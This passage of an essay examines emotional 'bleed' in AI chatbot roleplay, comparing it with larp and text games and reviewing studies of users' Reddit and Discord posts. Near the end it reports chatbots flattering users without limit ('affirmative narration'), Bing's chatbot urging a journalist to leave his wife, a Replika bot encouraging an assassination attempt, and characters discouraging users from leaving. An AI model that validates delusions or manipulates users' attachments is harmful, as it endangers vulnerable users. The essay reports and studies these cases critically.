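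Critics could also reject the assumption that there is no mind behind the text. *Deflating Deflationism* (Keeling, Grzankowski and colleagues, 2025) critically examines the arguments philosophers use to debunk the idea of minds in language models. But the existence of bleed doesn't depend on this dispute, since larpers experience bleed even though conscious people play the characters. If language models had minds, that would mainly change what users owed them.

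### Fiction that replies

A chatbot user can warn a character about what is coming and change the story, which a reader of *The Idiot* can't do for Myshkin. Voinea and colleagues therefore call a chatbot's text a responsive prop. The user's prompts shape the text, which then prescribes what the user imagines. They cite Ayrin, a 28-year-old woman who set up ChatGPT as a possessive boyfriend called Leo and shared her sexual fantasies with it. The model then built on one of these fantasies by giving Leo two other lovers, a part of the story that Ayrin hadn't written but that came partly from her.

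Their comparison of three kinds of fiction shows how unusual this is:

| | Novel | Video game | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control after release | The author has very little | Developers can update the game, and players can modify it | The company can change the model or block topics, while users steer the story |
| Fictional world | Fixed | Partly fixed and partly responsive | Adapts to the user with each exchange |
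| Audience's part | Reads and interprets | Acts within the game's limits | Helps to create the story |
| Timing | Separate sittings with natural stopping points | Separate sittings or continuous play, depending on the game | Any time, even alongside other activities |

The last row describes what chatbots allow, but not everyone uses them that way. Ruth's story runs for an hour each evening, which is more like reading a chapter of a novel than texting all day. Fiction can also affect people without replying to them. After Goethe published *The Sorrows of Young Werther* in 1774, suicides reportedly rose among young men, apparently because they identified with its hero. Those readers weren't playing Werther, so a strong effect from a story isn't enough to establish bleed.

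Voinea and colleagues make the comparison to work out who is responsible when fiction leads to harm, and they assign much of the responsibility to AI companies. They argue in part that chatbots are "leaky" fiction. The chat window looks like the one people use to text friends. The characters remember past conversations, flatter the user and can discuss the day's news. Novels have chapter headings and games have loading screens, but a chatbot often has nothing that marks where the fiction begins. Voinea and colleagues presume that companies designed chatbots this way for commercial reasons. Their argument is philosophical, and they did not measure whether any of these features makes users lose track of what is fictional.

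Bleed should increase as the fiction mixes more with the user's real life, but only up to a point. Beyond that, there may be too little fiction left for feelings to bleed out of. A woman who texts Leo all day about her shopping and her sister, for example, has something closer to a relationship than a story.

In *Talkative AI and the fiction of artificial minds* (2026), the Exeter philosopher Tom Roberts also defends fictionalism. The abstract, reprinted in Neuroscience News' *AI Make-Believe Allows Deep Emotional Bonds Without Moral Guilt*, describes conversations with AI as fictions that are interactive, co-constructed and "self-involving", meaning that users are part of what they imagine. The University of Exeter's *“Fictional” chatbots help explain popularity of artificial intelligence* adds the testable claim that people have few qualms about rebooting a chatbot or wiping its memory,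 and don't worry that it gets lonely between conversations, because they know that little is morally at stake.

### A character or a social partner?

Bhat (2025), in *Toward an Ethic of Synthetic Relationality*, takes the opposite view, writing that users experience intimacy with AI "not as fictional play, but as psychologically consequential connection". Fan fiction keeps it clear that its characters are made up, whereas an AI character adapts to the user and seems to remember a shared past, which users take as a sign that the relationship is mutual. Bhat stresses that this mutuality is simulated. The system cannot understand the user, answer for what it does or repair a relationship it has damaged.

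Bhat bases this partly on a survey of 344 Character.AI users, recruited in January 2025 from two Reddit forums, one of them for people in recovery from using the platform. In Bhat's coding, 84.5% of respondents described growing together with a character. Respondents were self-selected, and Bhat coded the answers alone and presents the results as a source of hypotheses. The survey covered users' habits, motives, uncomfortable experiences and overall impressions. It had no section on whether they regarded their chats as fiction, so it is weak evidence against fictionalism.

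Play and consequential connection can also overlap. Montola's larpers were playing, and one was still shaking at lunch. A better argument for Bhat's side is that some users never mention play. Lott and Hasselberger quote a person who has friends and family but also an AI companion called Mina, who "fills in some too quiet corners" of a solitary life in the city. The person seems to be describing company. Friend and Goffin, in *Chatbot-fictionalism and empathetic AI*, treat such cases as the background to the ethical debate, because critics fear that people who respond to chatbots as real persons become vulnerable to dependency and exploitation.

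Users are sometimes unsure whether a human is playing the character. Bell (2026), in *Social Chatbots and Character*, followed Character.AI's main Reddit forum from June to August 2024. Several users asked whether they had been talking to real people, despite a notice under every chat that everything characters say is made up. One had been acting out private daydreams when the character's reply began "wait what", and took this as a sign that a human was typing. Another, unnerved by characters that gave an age, a location and an Instagram account, sent one character the same message from several phones and concluded from the replies that no human was involved.

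These users had apparently been comfortable because they thought nobody was there. In a larp, alibi protects players from the judgement of the other people present. With an AI character, the belief that no other people are present gives users some of the same protection, which they lose if they suspect that someone is reading.

Bell also found that users distinguished between a character and the bot playing it. They complained that bots forgot their roles or described themselves wrongly, as a theatre critic might complain about an actor. Bell takes this as evidence that users attribute human agency to the bot. The wording alone can't establish that, since people also say that a printer refuses to print. But if Bell is right, some users imagine a player where a larp would have a real one, and they could have feelings about both the character and the imagined player.

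The most convincing description lies between the two views. Bell cites the literary scholar Marco Bernini's term "fictive double awareness", which means that users know they are the only human in the conversation but also partly forget it. If so, the same person could go from playing to confiding in a friend within an hour, without typing anything to mark the change.

### Guilt, recipes and a guild inspector

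Suppose a woman ends a year-long romance with an AI character and feels guilty even though she says he isn't real, as some of Bhat's respondents did. Her guilt counts against the University of Exeter's claim that people have few qualms about wiping a chatbot, but it doesn't show that she thinks he is real. One *Dragon Age* player presumably knew that the character Alistair had no feelings, but still couldn't bear to hurt him.

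Her response to the guilt is more informative, because believing he exists and imagining him lead to different actions. If she writes a last scene in which he moves to the coast and opens a boatyard, she is handling her guilt within the story. If she keeps paying for the service so that he won't be lonely, she is acting as though he exists when she is away. Even the payment isn't conclusive, since people also pay to keep a dead parent's phone line open to hear the voicemail greeting. Whether the guilt is bleed depends on where it came from. If her character swore never to leave and then broke the promise, the guilt may have started with the role. If she always wrote as herself, attachment explains it better.

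A man who asks a chatbot for recipes, and after some months starts wishing it good night, never agreed to play a game. On Walton's account, people take part in make-believe only if they consider themselves subject to its rules. This man follows no such rules, and Mallory accepts that some people who talk to bots aren't engaged in make-believe. The man's feelings may still be strong. Chatbots can also unsettle people who aren't playing a role. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot unsettled a journalist when it produced declarations of love. Neither man's reaction is bleed, because there was no character for it to come from.

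A fictionalist could reply that the man with the recipes is pretending without noticing it. But researchers could say the same of every user who denied pretending, which could make the theory impossible to disprove. A more useful question is whether anything is true in the chat that he wouldn't accept as true outside it. If the chatbot has a bakery in Lisbon and a bad knee, there is a fiction, however casually he treats it, but there is hardly any if the chatbot offers only recipes and sympathy.

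Ruth's case is harder. She has Wil complain to Brandt about a guild inspector, a thinly disguised version of her manager, who keeps talking over him. Brandt tells Wil to put his objections in writing. The next morning Ruth emails her manager.

Walton distinguishes between two uses of make-believe, and Mallory applies the distinction to chatbots. People usually care about what happens in the story, but they can also use make-believe to deal with the real world, as when we imagine Italy as a boot to remember that the town of Crotone is in the arch. Ruth is using the inspector in a similar way. She took the advice deliberately, which Hugaas would class as reasoning from experience, not bleed. But if she then walks into a meeting with her manager still feeling an apprentice's fear of the guild, that fear is bleed-out from the same scene as the advice.

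On the social-partner view, Ruth is confiding in Brandt, and the workshop is just the setting. This view becomes more plausible as she disguises her own situation less. If she starts using her manager's real name and writing as herself, she is no longer playing Wil, and nothing more can bleed from him. Either way, Ruth may trust Brandt's advice more than she should. The model's only information about her manager is what she has typed, and Roberts warns that AI characters can be friendly and convincing even when they are unreliable.

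### Attachment, the ELIZA effect, dependence and delusion

A user can experience bleed along with any of these four things, and an outsider could easily mistake one for another. The best way to tell them apart is to ask what would change the user's reaction.

Bleed depends on the user's role. If two people play through the same trial with the same AI judge, one as the accused and the other as the prosecutor, bleed should leave them with different feelings, perhaps shame for the accused and triumph for the prosecutor. Someone who only reads the transcripts should feel less of either. None of the alternative explanations predicts this pattern.

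Psychologists use "parasocial" for one-sided attachment to a media figure, such as a singer or a television character. This attachment doesn't depend on the part the fan plays. A woman who loves Simon "Ghost" Riley from *Call of Duty* will probably keep loving him whether her own character is a medic or a spy, and she may be annoyed if the chatbot gets him wrong. Bell found many complaints of this kind about chatbots based on existing characters. "One-sided" fits AI characters awkwardly because they respond to the user, and the attachment is one-sided only if the system feels nothing in return.

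In the ELIZA effect, the user responds to the program itself. A user who apologises to the chatbot for rerolling its replies is treating the software as something with feelings, which is different from apologising to Brandt, within the story, for Wil's rudeness. The effect doesn't require a story, a role or earlier fondness for the character. It can appear within minutes, as it seemed to with Weizenbaum's secretary. If her case is typical, knowing how the program works doesn't prevent the effect, so reminding users that the character is "just AI" may achieve little.

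Dependence is a loss of control over use. Its signs are craving, repeated failures to stop, and continued use despite harm to the rest of the user's life. A dependent user might get through a dozen characters a night and care about none of them. If one disappeared, another would do, whereas someone attached to that character would find little comfort in a replacement. But bleed can happen to someone who plays once a month and has no trouble stopping.

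In delusion, a person keeps a false belief despite good evidence against it and may act on it. The user with several phones had a suspicion, tested it and gave it up, which a deluded person would be unlikely to do. The larpers who reached for guns they weren't wearing had kept a habit from the game, but there is no sign that they still believed they were in the Wild West. The man who tried to assassinate Queen Elizabeth at Windsor Castle in 2021, encouraged by a Replika chatbot, is a far more serious case. In an interview with Nautilus, the Exeter philosopher Lucy Osler argues that people can "hallucinate with" chatbots, so that a false picture of the world develops between them. Roleplay could make this worse, because an AI character that continues the story from whatever the user supplies is poor at correcting mistakes.

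Researchers could separate several of these explanations by giving three groups the same AI character for a month. One group would play a role, another would talk to the character as themselves, and the third would read other people's transcripts. If all three groups changed in the same way, the character alone would be enough to explain the change. If both groups that talked to the character changed more than the readers, interaction would matter. Only an additional effect in the role-playing group, related to what their own characters had gone through, would be good evidence of bleed.

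## What do users say they carry over from AI roleplay?

Users describe bleed from AI roleplay in both directions. Many write about stories that made them cry or comforted them, and about bringing their own troubles into the fiction. Fewer describe becoming more like the character they play, and the only evidence that users confuse memories of chats with memories of real events is a quote from one user. Nearly all of this evidence comes from four 2026 studies of Reddit and Discord posts.

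### How the researchers chose the posts

The study that deals most directly with bleed is by Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*. They wanted to know what teenagers say about their relationships with AI companions and about relying on them too much. They began with 895,600 posts from 260 Reddit communities and narrowed these down in four steps:

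1. A keyword search left 9,884 posts.
2. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, judged that people aged 13 to 17 had probably written 6,511 of them.
3. Removing duplicates, deleted text and the shortest posts left 5,608.
4. The same model copied out relevant passages, and the researchers kept only those that matched the original exactly. This left 17,053 quotations from 3,930 posts by 3,523 authors.

Software then sorted the quotations into topics by similarity of meaning. It could not place 38% of them, which the researchers left out of their interpretation. Two of the researchers read the rest topic by topic, settled on 53 topics and arranged them in seven overlapping groups. One group, on how roleplay affects identity, memory and emotional life, contains 929 quotations from 664 posts.

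The group of 664 combines three topics: the quality of roleplay, serious emotional attachment, and "AI psychosis", a popular term for delusions that develop during chatbot use. A complaint about a dull scene could fall under the first topic, and a comment on a news story under the third, so 664 is not the number of people who reported bleed. Some of the most relevant accounts, about guilt, pronouns and practising for real conversations, appear elsewhere in the study, in a discussion of chatbots as an always-available source of support.

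The search also favoured unhappy users. Its keywords included "lonely", "feel guilty", "crying over chatbot" and "losing touch with reality", and a post scored extra points if it combined attachment with distress. The instructions for copying out passages then prioritised dependence, loneliness, trouble at school and other harms. The first step would probably have excluded Ruth, the contented billing clerk from the invented example. Because the researchers searched for guilt, it is unsurprising that they found it, and the balance of good and bad experiences in their sample can't be taken as the balance among users.

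Nobody verified the posters' ages. GPT-4o-mini inferred which posts were teen-relevant from clues such as a stated age, homework or parents' rules. In a test on 1,000 posts, 95% of the posts it labelled teen-relevant were labelled correctly, and it missed 26% of the teen-relevant posts. These figures measure how well the model read the clues, so an adult who wrote convincingly about exams could still be counted as a teenager. The method also favours posts about daily life, because a fifteen-year-old who wrote only about a fantasy story would have given the model very few clues.

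Ma, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions*, studied how users shape an AI character's identity and their own. They analysed 22,374 posts and comments from top-ranked threads on Character.AI's main Reddit forum, dating from October 2022 to March 2025. Three researchers developed the categories by hand, and GPT-4o-mini then applied them to the full set. The model was least reliable on emotion, assigning 74 emotion codes in a 400-post check where the researchers assigned 33. Its count of 4,432 posts about emotional attachment, a fifth of the total, may therefore be much too high. The category is also far broader than bleed, since it includes gratitude, addiction and grief over a deleted character.

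In *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation*, Blake, Carter and Velloso (2026) studied Character.AI's official server on the chat platform Discord. They read 4,172 posts in which members introduced themselves, and 2,088 of these gave an age between 13 and 17. Of the 2,110 members who said they were under 18, 59% had created at least one character. The introductions indicate who was on the server, but the findings about how young people play are based mainly on 148 posts from other channels, written before the company closed open-ended chat to under-18s.

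In the fourth study, Kieserman and colleagues analyzed character sheets and Reddit posts. They too paid special attention to troubled use, gathering 830 posts from a small forum about chatbot addiction and from searches for the word "addiction" in other forums.

The three Reddit studies may include some of the same posts, so one person's experience could look like two people's. All of Ma and colleagues' material and more than half of Namvarpour and colleagues' quotations come from the same forum, and Kieserman and colleagues don't name the seven forums they used. Readers can't check for duplicates by comparing quotations, because all three teams reworded them to protect the users. The rewording also hides small clues, such as whether someone originally wrote "I" or "my character".

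### The accounts by type and direction

| What users describe | Type and direction | Reported by | How well attested |
|---|---|---|---|
| A story makes them cry or comforts them | Emotional, bleed-out | All four studies | Many accounts, but few mention how long the feeling lasted |
| Trouble with family, friends or school shapes the story | Emotional, bleed-in | Blake and colleagues, Kieserman and colleagues, Namvarpour and colleagues | Many accounts, though users often do it on purpose |
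| They feel guilty towards an AI character, or real people disappoint them by comparison | Relationship, bleed-out | Namvarpour and colleagues, Kieserman and colleagues | A few accounts |
| They grow like the character they play | Identity, bleed-out | Namvarpour and colleagues | Three quotations |
| They try out a gender in play and recognise it as their own | Identity or emancipatory, bleed-out | Ma and colleagues, Namvarpour and colleagues | A few accounts, mostly of deliberate experiments |
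| They use something in life that they practised in play | Bleed-out or ordinary learning | Kieserman and colleagues, Namvarpour and colleagues | A few accounts |
| They can't tell whether something happened in a chat or in life | Fits no established type | Namvarpour and colleagues | One quotation |

The studies contain almost no reports of memetic bleed, such as borrowed opinions, or procedural bleed, such as habits. Hugaas would expect few reports of habits, since people seldom notice their own. The researchers also weren't looking for borrowed opinions or turns of phrase, so the lack of reports about them is weak evidence that users don't pick them up.

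### Growing like one's character

One user in Namvarpour and colleagues' sample noticed, after stepping back from the app, that the characters they often played were affecting how they behaved and how they saw their own personality. Another thought their personality outside the app was moving towards the persona they used in it. A third had become more like their characters than they were comfortable with. Namvarpour and colleagues call this identity bleed, which fits how larp theorists use the term.

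These are the clearest reports of bleed in any of the four studies, because the change comes from the part the user played and fondness for an AI character would not explain it. But there are only three quotations, and Namvarpour and colleagues don't report how many other posts resembled them.

All three users believed that playing had changed them. They may be right, but teenagers' personalities change anyway, and people often invent characters who resemble the person they hope to become. A shy girl who plays a bold knight at fifteen and is bolder at sixteen may have chosen the knight because she was already changing. The users described the change only afterwards, so their accounts can't show whether it began before the roleplay. The third account is harder to explain this way because that user felt uneasy about the change, and someone growing towards their own ideal would have less reason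 to feel uneasy.

Carryover can also be deliberate. Blake and colleagues cite research in which a participant wanted to try out a character's traits and perhaps "weave them into my daily behaviour". Picking and practising traits is closer to self-improvement than to bleed, although some traits might take hold without practice.

Other users separate themselves from the characters they play. A lesbian in Ma and colleagues' sample sometimes played romances with male characters, which she found fun because she was not her character. An older user on Discord recalled writing long stories as an "edgy child" in which characters were tortured, and insisted that "it meant nothing". Accounts like these are useful because people rarely post about stories that left them unchanged. The number of such users is unknown.

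The three users who grew more like their characters were clearly playing a role, but researchers have also begun to use the word "bleed" where the role is much less clear. *YES! YES! I absolutely love this insight!* (2026) applies it to the journalist Kevin Roose's unsettling conversation with Microsoft's Bing chatbot, while acknowledging that we can't know whether Roose experienced the conversation as roleplay.

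### Trying out a gender

A Character.AI user in Namvarpour and colleagues' sample found it less awkward to try different pronouns with a chatbot than with another person, and this helped them realise that their assigned gender didn't fit. A user in Ma and colleagues' study, who was already questioning their gender, tried he/him pronouns with AI characters, loved it and concluded that they were trans. Another user in that study played a male persona to be the man they wanted to be, and was glad to show emotion to something that would never tell anyone.

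Larp theorists might call this emancipatory bleed, since the users found a freedom in play that they lacked elsewhere. But it also fits what Hugaas means by reasoning from experience, which is trying something to see how it feels and then drawing a conclusion. Both could happen in one evening, or the pleasure of being called "he" might stay with a user for days before they decide what it means.

At least one of these users was questioning their gender before they tried the pronouns, so for that user roleplay helped answer an existing question. Blake and colleagues classed 27% of the people who posted introductions on Discord as non-binary, counting anyone whose pronouns were something other than simply "she/her" or "he/him". Gender exploration is likely to come up often in such a group, whether roleplay prompts people to question their gender or people who are already questioning it seek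 out roleplay.

The studies' counts don't measure how common this is. Ma and colleagues counted 1,166 posts in which users enacted a persona, but these include posts by people who played dragons and ghosts. Namvarpour and colleagues have a topic called gender exploration, but it is part of a group of 801 posts that also includes complaints about characters' personalities and about characters that ignored a refusal.

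In these experiments, AI characters sometimes get the user's or persona's gender wrong. One user specified a persona's gender and pronouns, but the chatbot kept describing body parts the persona didn't have. Another had to edit the reply every time a character called him "she". "Stop assuming everyone is automatically a she", a young Discord user complained. By the time a character gets the gender right, the user may have done a lot of work to be recognized.

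### Tears and comfort

Ma and colleagues describe a user who role-played a scene in which their partner had cheated and was trying to make up for it. The AI character apologised, but added that the user hadn't been enough for him. The user suddenly realised they were crying, and suspected that their own low self-esteem was showing. If so, an old insecurity had entered the story (bleed-in) and affected the user again through the character's reply (bleed-out) within a few lines. Larpers describe a similar loop when a scene touches on past trauma.

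Others want to cry or let out anger. Some of the young people on Discord created "angst" characters, who might be traumatised, cruel or unable to offer comfort. One planned to talk to such a character at night because they were bored and wanted to cry. Another expected to cry before school and said "you just gotta burst sometimes". A third said these characters helped them get their anger out.

Blake and colleagues argue that this intentional use conflicts with research that treats it as harmful when an AI character's mood affects a user. They have a point, because a teenager who seeks out a sad story and feels better afterwards has got what they wanted, as many of Montola's larpers did. But users wrote the posts for other fans on a public server, and Blake and colleagues acknowledge that these users may have shared humorous and playful experiences while keeping serious problems to themselves.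 The study's sample probably leans towards cheerful experiences, whereas Namvarpour and colleagues' sample leans towards distress.

Comfort is as common a theme as sadness. One user in Namvarpour and colleagues' sample said maternal characters gave them a feeling of care that made them genuinely happy. A user in Kieserman and colleagues' study reported feeling healthier after bonding with characters who acted as parents. On Discord, young people described "comfort bots" for exams, periods and moving house, and one enjoyed being able to "imagine that Ghost is with me and protecting me".

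Almost none of these users say how long the feeling lasted, so some may be describing emotions that ended with the roleplay, which would not be bleed-out. The user who imagined Ghost's protection comes closer to bleed-out if the feeling continued away from the screen, but the post doesn't make this clear.

### Guilt, comparison and embarrassment

A student in Namvarpour and colleagues' sample felt guilty about pursuing someone at school because it seemed to hurt the chatbot, even though they knew it wasn't real. Another user said that when they mentioned going away for a while, the character acted upset and didn't want them to leave. Such replies may encourage guilt like the student's. Whether the student's guilt was relationship bleed or attachment depends on whether they had been playing a role, which the reworded quotation doesn't show.

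Some users also began to find real people disappointing. One user in Namvarpour and colleagues' study got most of what they wanted from a chatbot and found that this made it harder for real people to meet their expectations. A user in Kieserman and colleagues' study expected never to find a partner as perfect as their chatbot had been. These two users may be the same person, whose post ended up in both studies.

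The character sheets show what kinds of relationship users could be comparing with real ones. Among the 1,468 popular characters that Kieserman and colleagues examined, creators had set up 63% for romance or another form of intimacy, and the remaining figures are for particular features of the relationship:

| Feature of the character sheet | Popular characters | Random sample |
|---|---|---|
| Intimate relationship | 63% | 51% |
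| Power imbalance | 26% | 16% |
| Violence or abuse | 22% | 12% |
| Unhealthy attachment, such as obsessive jealousy | 18% | 9% |

A jealous mafia boss is an unlikely model for a perfect partner. He is a familiar character in romance novels, and many readers enjoy him without wanting to meet him. In NYU Tandon's *Love, Power and Fantasy in the Age of AI Companions*, Kieserman describes the characters as generally "more similar to fan fiction" than to a replacement for companionship. If most users treat them that way, they may rarely compare them with real partners, though the character sheets alone can't confirm this.

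Ma and colleagues counted 552 posts about users' shame, or fear of shame, if others discovered their chats. One user had stopped giving personas their real name because they were terrified that someone they knew might read the chats. Another was relieved that they could deny the chats were theirs, since the chats contained no real details.

Larpers can rely on alibi, the shared agreement that players aren't judged for what their characters do, but an AI roleplayer's parents and classmates have never agreed to this. One user doesn't expect "that was my character, not me" to work, and plans to claim that somebody else wrote the roleplay.

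### When a chat feels like a memory

Namvarpour and colleagues describe a user who sometimes had trouble telling whether a remembered event had happened in ordinary life or in an AI chat. They suggest that some interactions had entered the user's autobiographical memory, the store of events from a person's own life.

One reworded sentence is weak evidence for that. People often wonder whether they locked the door or only meant to, or whether they heard a story from a friend or in a dream. A user who spends hours describing conversations in the first person would have more chances to make this ordinary kind of mistake. It would be more serious if they acted on the false memory, for instance by staying angry with a real friend over a quarrel that happened only in a story, but nothing like that appears in the account.

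Memory confusion also doesn't fit neatly into the existing types of bleed. It isn't a feeling or a habit, and calling it memetic would stretch a term meant for ideas and opinions. Unlike in the earlier examples, the user doesn't know where the material came from.

Ma and colleagues, who counted 235 posts about characters that represented a dead person or pet, report a related fear. One user who had made a character of their late girlfriend felt numb but comforted at being able to pretend she was still there. Another user warned them that the character would inevitably differ slightly from her and could eclipse their memory of the real woman, so that they would lose her twice. The bereaved user did not report that this had come true. Old photographs and family anecdotes can also crowd out other memories of the dead, but a character also produces new sentences in the person's voice.

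### What users bring into the story

The evidence that people bring things from their lives into AI roleplay is stronger, because the characters they make show it. Young Discord users created copies of themselves, an annoying younger sister, and a trio of "fake friends" who leave the user out. One chose an English teacher as a favourite character. A 14-year-old liked family characters "because I have family issues", and a 17-year-old recreated middle school, with parents and teachers, to relive it.

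Most of this is intentional, and deliberately using material from one's own life isn't necessarily bleed. Bleed is clearer when a user's feelings affect how they play. One young person, whose characters struggled with mental health, wrote, "I tend to project on my personas during RP". This user's state of mind shapes the characters from one scene to the next, although the user is aware of it.

Fiction can also give users enough distance to approach something painful. One person in Namvarpour and colleagues' sample used invented scenarios this way, and another found it easier to describe panic through a roleplay scene than to explain it to someone directly. For these users, playing close to home seems to have created more distance than talking about the trouble as themselves, although it is supposed to reduce distance.

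These young people also changed characters often. One named Cyn from the series *Murder Drones* as their favourite in November 2024 and Pure Vanilla Cookie, from a mobile game, in February 2025. Blake and colleagues compare this rotation to the way people follow shows and games. The rotation limits what the study can show about roleplay sustained for months, and none of the four studies recorded how long each poster had stayed with the same character. Long-term roleplay may still matter if the user keeps one persona while changing AI characters.

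### Practice for real life

Three users in Namvarpour and colleagues' study describe benefits outside the chat. Practising romantic conversations gave one the confidence to tell a crush that they liked him. Another, who used the companion app Replika, worked out what they did and didn't want from a relationship. A third found that starting a new roleplay sometimes helped them understand a problem in their everyday life. The study's search terms and instructions mostly targeted problems, so its sample probably underrepresents experiences like these.

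The most detailed account comes from a user in Kieserman and colleagues' study, who roleplayed situations that had previously triggered mental health episodes because with an AI they could control the scene and nobody would get hurt. They called this an important part of their recovery and said it had helped them develop better strategies for their life. A user in Ma and colleagues' sample worked through trauma with AI characters while also seeing a therapist, so even the user would find it hard to know how much of any improvement came from the roleplay and how much from the therapy.

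Some users later change their minds. One user in Kieserman and colleagues' study had spent almost seven hours a day on the platform, believing it was a magic cure, and then concluded that it was making them lonelier. If researchers had collected only an earlier post, they might have counted this person as someone who benefited.

Blake and colleagues cite one figure from outside these forums. In a survey by the nonprofit Common Sense Media, 39% of teens reported transferring social skills from AI to their real lives. This suggests that such experiences extend beyond a few enthusiastic posters. But the survey relies on teenagers' own judgement of their skills and doesn't separate roleplay from other conversations with AI.

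Many of these gains would count as learning under Hugaas's distinction, as would the improvements in writing that users repeatedly mentioned on Discord, where one teenager had turned a roleplay plot into three books. The confession to the crush could be learning or bleed. It was learning if the user rehearsed as themselves, much like practising in front of a mirror, but a welcome form of bleed if they played someone braver and kept some of that courage when they met him.

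## What makes bleed stronger or weaker with an AI character than in larp?

A single scene of AI roleplay probably causes milder bleed than a larp scene because the user is typing alone, but the story can run for months alongside ordinary life, which gives bleed many more chances to occur. This is an inference, because nobody has compared similar people playing the same story as a larp and with an AI character. The effects in the table instead come from larp theory, players' accounts and studies of single features.

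| Feature | Larp | AI roleplay | Likely effect of the AI version on bleed | Measured or inferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ending | Fixed, usually within days | None unless the user writes one | More everyday bleed, less grief over a final scene | Inferred |
| Other people | Players and organisers | Nobody | Less bleed between real people, but nobody to notice when it happens | Inferred |
| Partner | Has needs and limits | Adapts to the user | More attachment to the AI character, perhaps less bleed from the user's own | Agreement measured, mostly outside roleplay; effect on bleed inferred |
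| Body | Movement, voice and sometimes touch | Text | Less | Inferred |
| Setting | Costume and venue | The phone used for messages | More | Inferred |
| Memory | Players remember most of a short story | Partial, with errors | Unclear | Errors measured, effect inferred |
| Control | Nobody can undo a scene | The user can reroll or edit any reply | More bleed-in, fewer painful surprises | Inferred |
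| Leaving | Conspicuous, and may disrupt others' play | Closing an app | Less | Inferred from players' accounts |

### Text games that never close

Larp differs from AI roleplay in so many ways that it is hard to tell which differences affect bleed. A closer comparison is a MUSH, a text-based online world that is always open, where people type what their characters say and do, sometimes for years. Like AI roleplay, it has no costumes, physical venue or final scene, but humans play the other characters.

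MUSH players report bleed. In *How to mitigate Bleed (player vs character emotional response)*, a forum discussion, one describes crying through scenes in which their character lost a friend he had loved for years. A larper who was fairly new to MUSHes thought bleed could be much stronger there, because characters last longer and interact more. Another contributor with experience of both thought that MUSH players spend far more time together in character, but that meeting face to face in larp has a stronger physical effect. An interview study summarised in University XP's *emotional experiences in online text based tabletop role playing games* also found that text-only play could affect people beyond the game.

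Sindome is another text game that is always open. In *Guide*, a forum post about managing bleed, a player recalls sending the staff a "paranoid" complaint that a rival was cheating. A few hours later, the player realised that their character's suspicions had become their own. The post also mentions people using the game's slang in real life, or putting "say" in front of sentences when they were out of character. Players can evidently pick up habits as well as feelings through text. Sindome's help page calls bleed inevitable in most cases.

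These accounts come from enthusiasts on two forums and can't show how common bleed is, but they do show that it needs neither a physical performance nor a set ending. The accusation of cheating required another person, as do the romances MUSH players describe in which only one player develops real feelings. Crying over a dead friend or typing a stray "say" requires only a typed story. This suggests that AI roleplay should prevent some of the most destructive bleed in human games, such as the death threats against Stef Howsare, the organiser of a vampire game, but leave plenty of private bleed.

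AI roleplay involves no physical acting and no audience, which are good reasons to expect it to be less intense than larp. A larper whose heart is racing from a battle may mistake that for a feeling about someone else, which is less likely to happen to a user on a sofa. Larpers also cry or rage in front of others, whose reactions can make the scene more intense. An AI character's replies can do this too, but only through text.

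Leaving is also easier. A MUSH player can walk away from the keyboard mid-scene, whereas a larper whose boss is screaming at them has to get out of a room. But other players can make a text game hard to leave. In Sindome, characters tease those who have been away for taking a "cryo nap", and one player said this shamed people into playing when they needed a break. An AI user has no fellow players to do this, although some AI characters' replies discourage leaving.

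The lack of a boundary around play probably has the opposite effect. One contributor to *How to mitigate Bleed* points out that larpers often have nothing else to do on the day of an event, while MUSH players fit the game around the rest of their lives. AI roleplay fits into even smaller gaps because the user doesn't have to wait for anyone to come online. Ruth, the billing clerk in the invented example, could quarrel with the bookbinder Brandt on her phone at lunch and be in a meeting two minutes later. She has no costume to take off and no drive home, and the chat looks much like her messages from friends, which is part of what Voinea and colleagues mean by "leaky" fiction.

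The short gap between a scene and whatever the user does next is a more plausible cause of stronger bleed than hours of play. Hours made no detectable difference in the Dungeons & Dragons study, although all its players had three months with their characters. Researchers could test the effect of the gap by asking some users to wait twenty minutes after each session before doing anything else.

### "Yes, and yes"

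Improvisers and larpers often follow a principle called "yes, and", which means accepting what another player offers and building on it. Suppose Wil, the apprentice Ruth plays, announces that he will open his own bindery. A human playing Brandt might accept this and add that the guild must inspect Wil's tools first, and that Brandt can't spare him before winter. These additions give Wil a problem to solve and Brandt interests of his own.

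Roine, Refsum and Rettberg argue in *YES! YES! I absolutely love this insight!* that chatbots accept and build on what the user offers but don't resist it, so the result is more like "yes, and yes". If the user suggests that Wil open a bindery, the chatbot replies that of course he should, that he has the best hands in the port, and that customers will queue down the street. They call this affirmative narration, storytelling that validates the user's contributions at every stage. The chatbot's replies follow familiar story templates, or masterplots, which also give the user a part, such as the lone inventor or the misunderstood loner.

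A chatbot's story can move from one template to another without ending. In May 2025, a Canadian recruiter named Allan Brooks spent three weeks discussing with ChatGPT what he came to believe was a new branch of mathematics. The plot never resolved. Whenever he had doubts, it changed, first from a story about a neglected genius to a techno-thriller, and then to one about government surveillance.

This analysis is a close reading of a few published conversations. Journalists and lawyers selected many of the excerpts because something had gone badly wrong, so the excerpts can show how affirmation works but not how often it happens. Roine, Refsum and Rettberg believe that training for user engagement taught chatbots to tell stories this way, but the transcripts can't establish that. Most of the users in their cases didn't think they were roleplaying.

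### Kevin Roose and Bing

Their first case is a two-hour conversation in February 2023 between Kevin Roose, a New York Times technology journalist, and Microsoft's Bing chatbot. Bing's first replies were formal and described it as a mode of a search engine. Roose asked how it felt about its rules and what new ability it would like. After four such questions, its replies became emotional and almost childlike, and included a wish to see the northern lights.

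Roose then asked who had trained it. The chatbot named Alice, Bob and Carol, stock names in textbook examples, and supplied surnames when he asked for them. When he asked whether those were their real names, it changed the story so that the three were hiding their identities. He suggested that its makers feared it would become too powerful and betray them, and it responded with a story about a dangerous machine. When he wrote that he trusted and liked it, the story became a romance in which the chatbot was called Sydney and wanted him to leave his wife.

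Roine, Refsum and Rettberg explain this as a feedback loop. A language model predicts likely next words from the conversation so far, so every question that treated Bing as a person made a personal reply more likely. They describe Roose's unease afterwards as bleed, because he had played along as a human talking to a sentient machine, whether or not he knew he was playing a role.

The feedback loop is convincing, but the case for bleed is weak. Roose was asking questions as a journalist, and what disturbed him was the chatbot's behaviour. Someone who only read the transcript might have been disturbed for the same reason. The case would be stronger if his own part had stayed with him, for example if he had felt guilty for weeks about rejecting Sydney.

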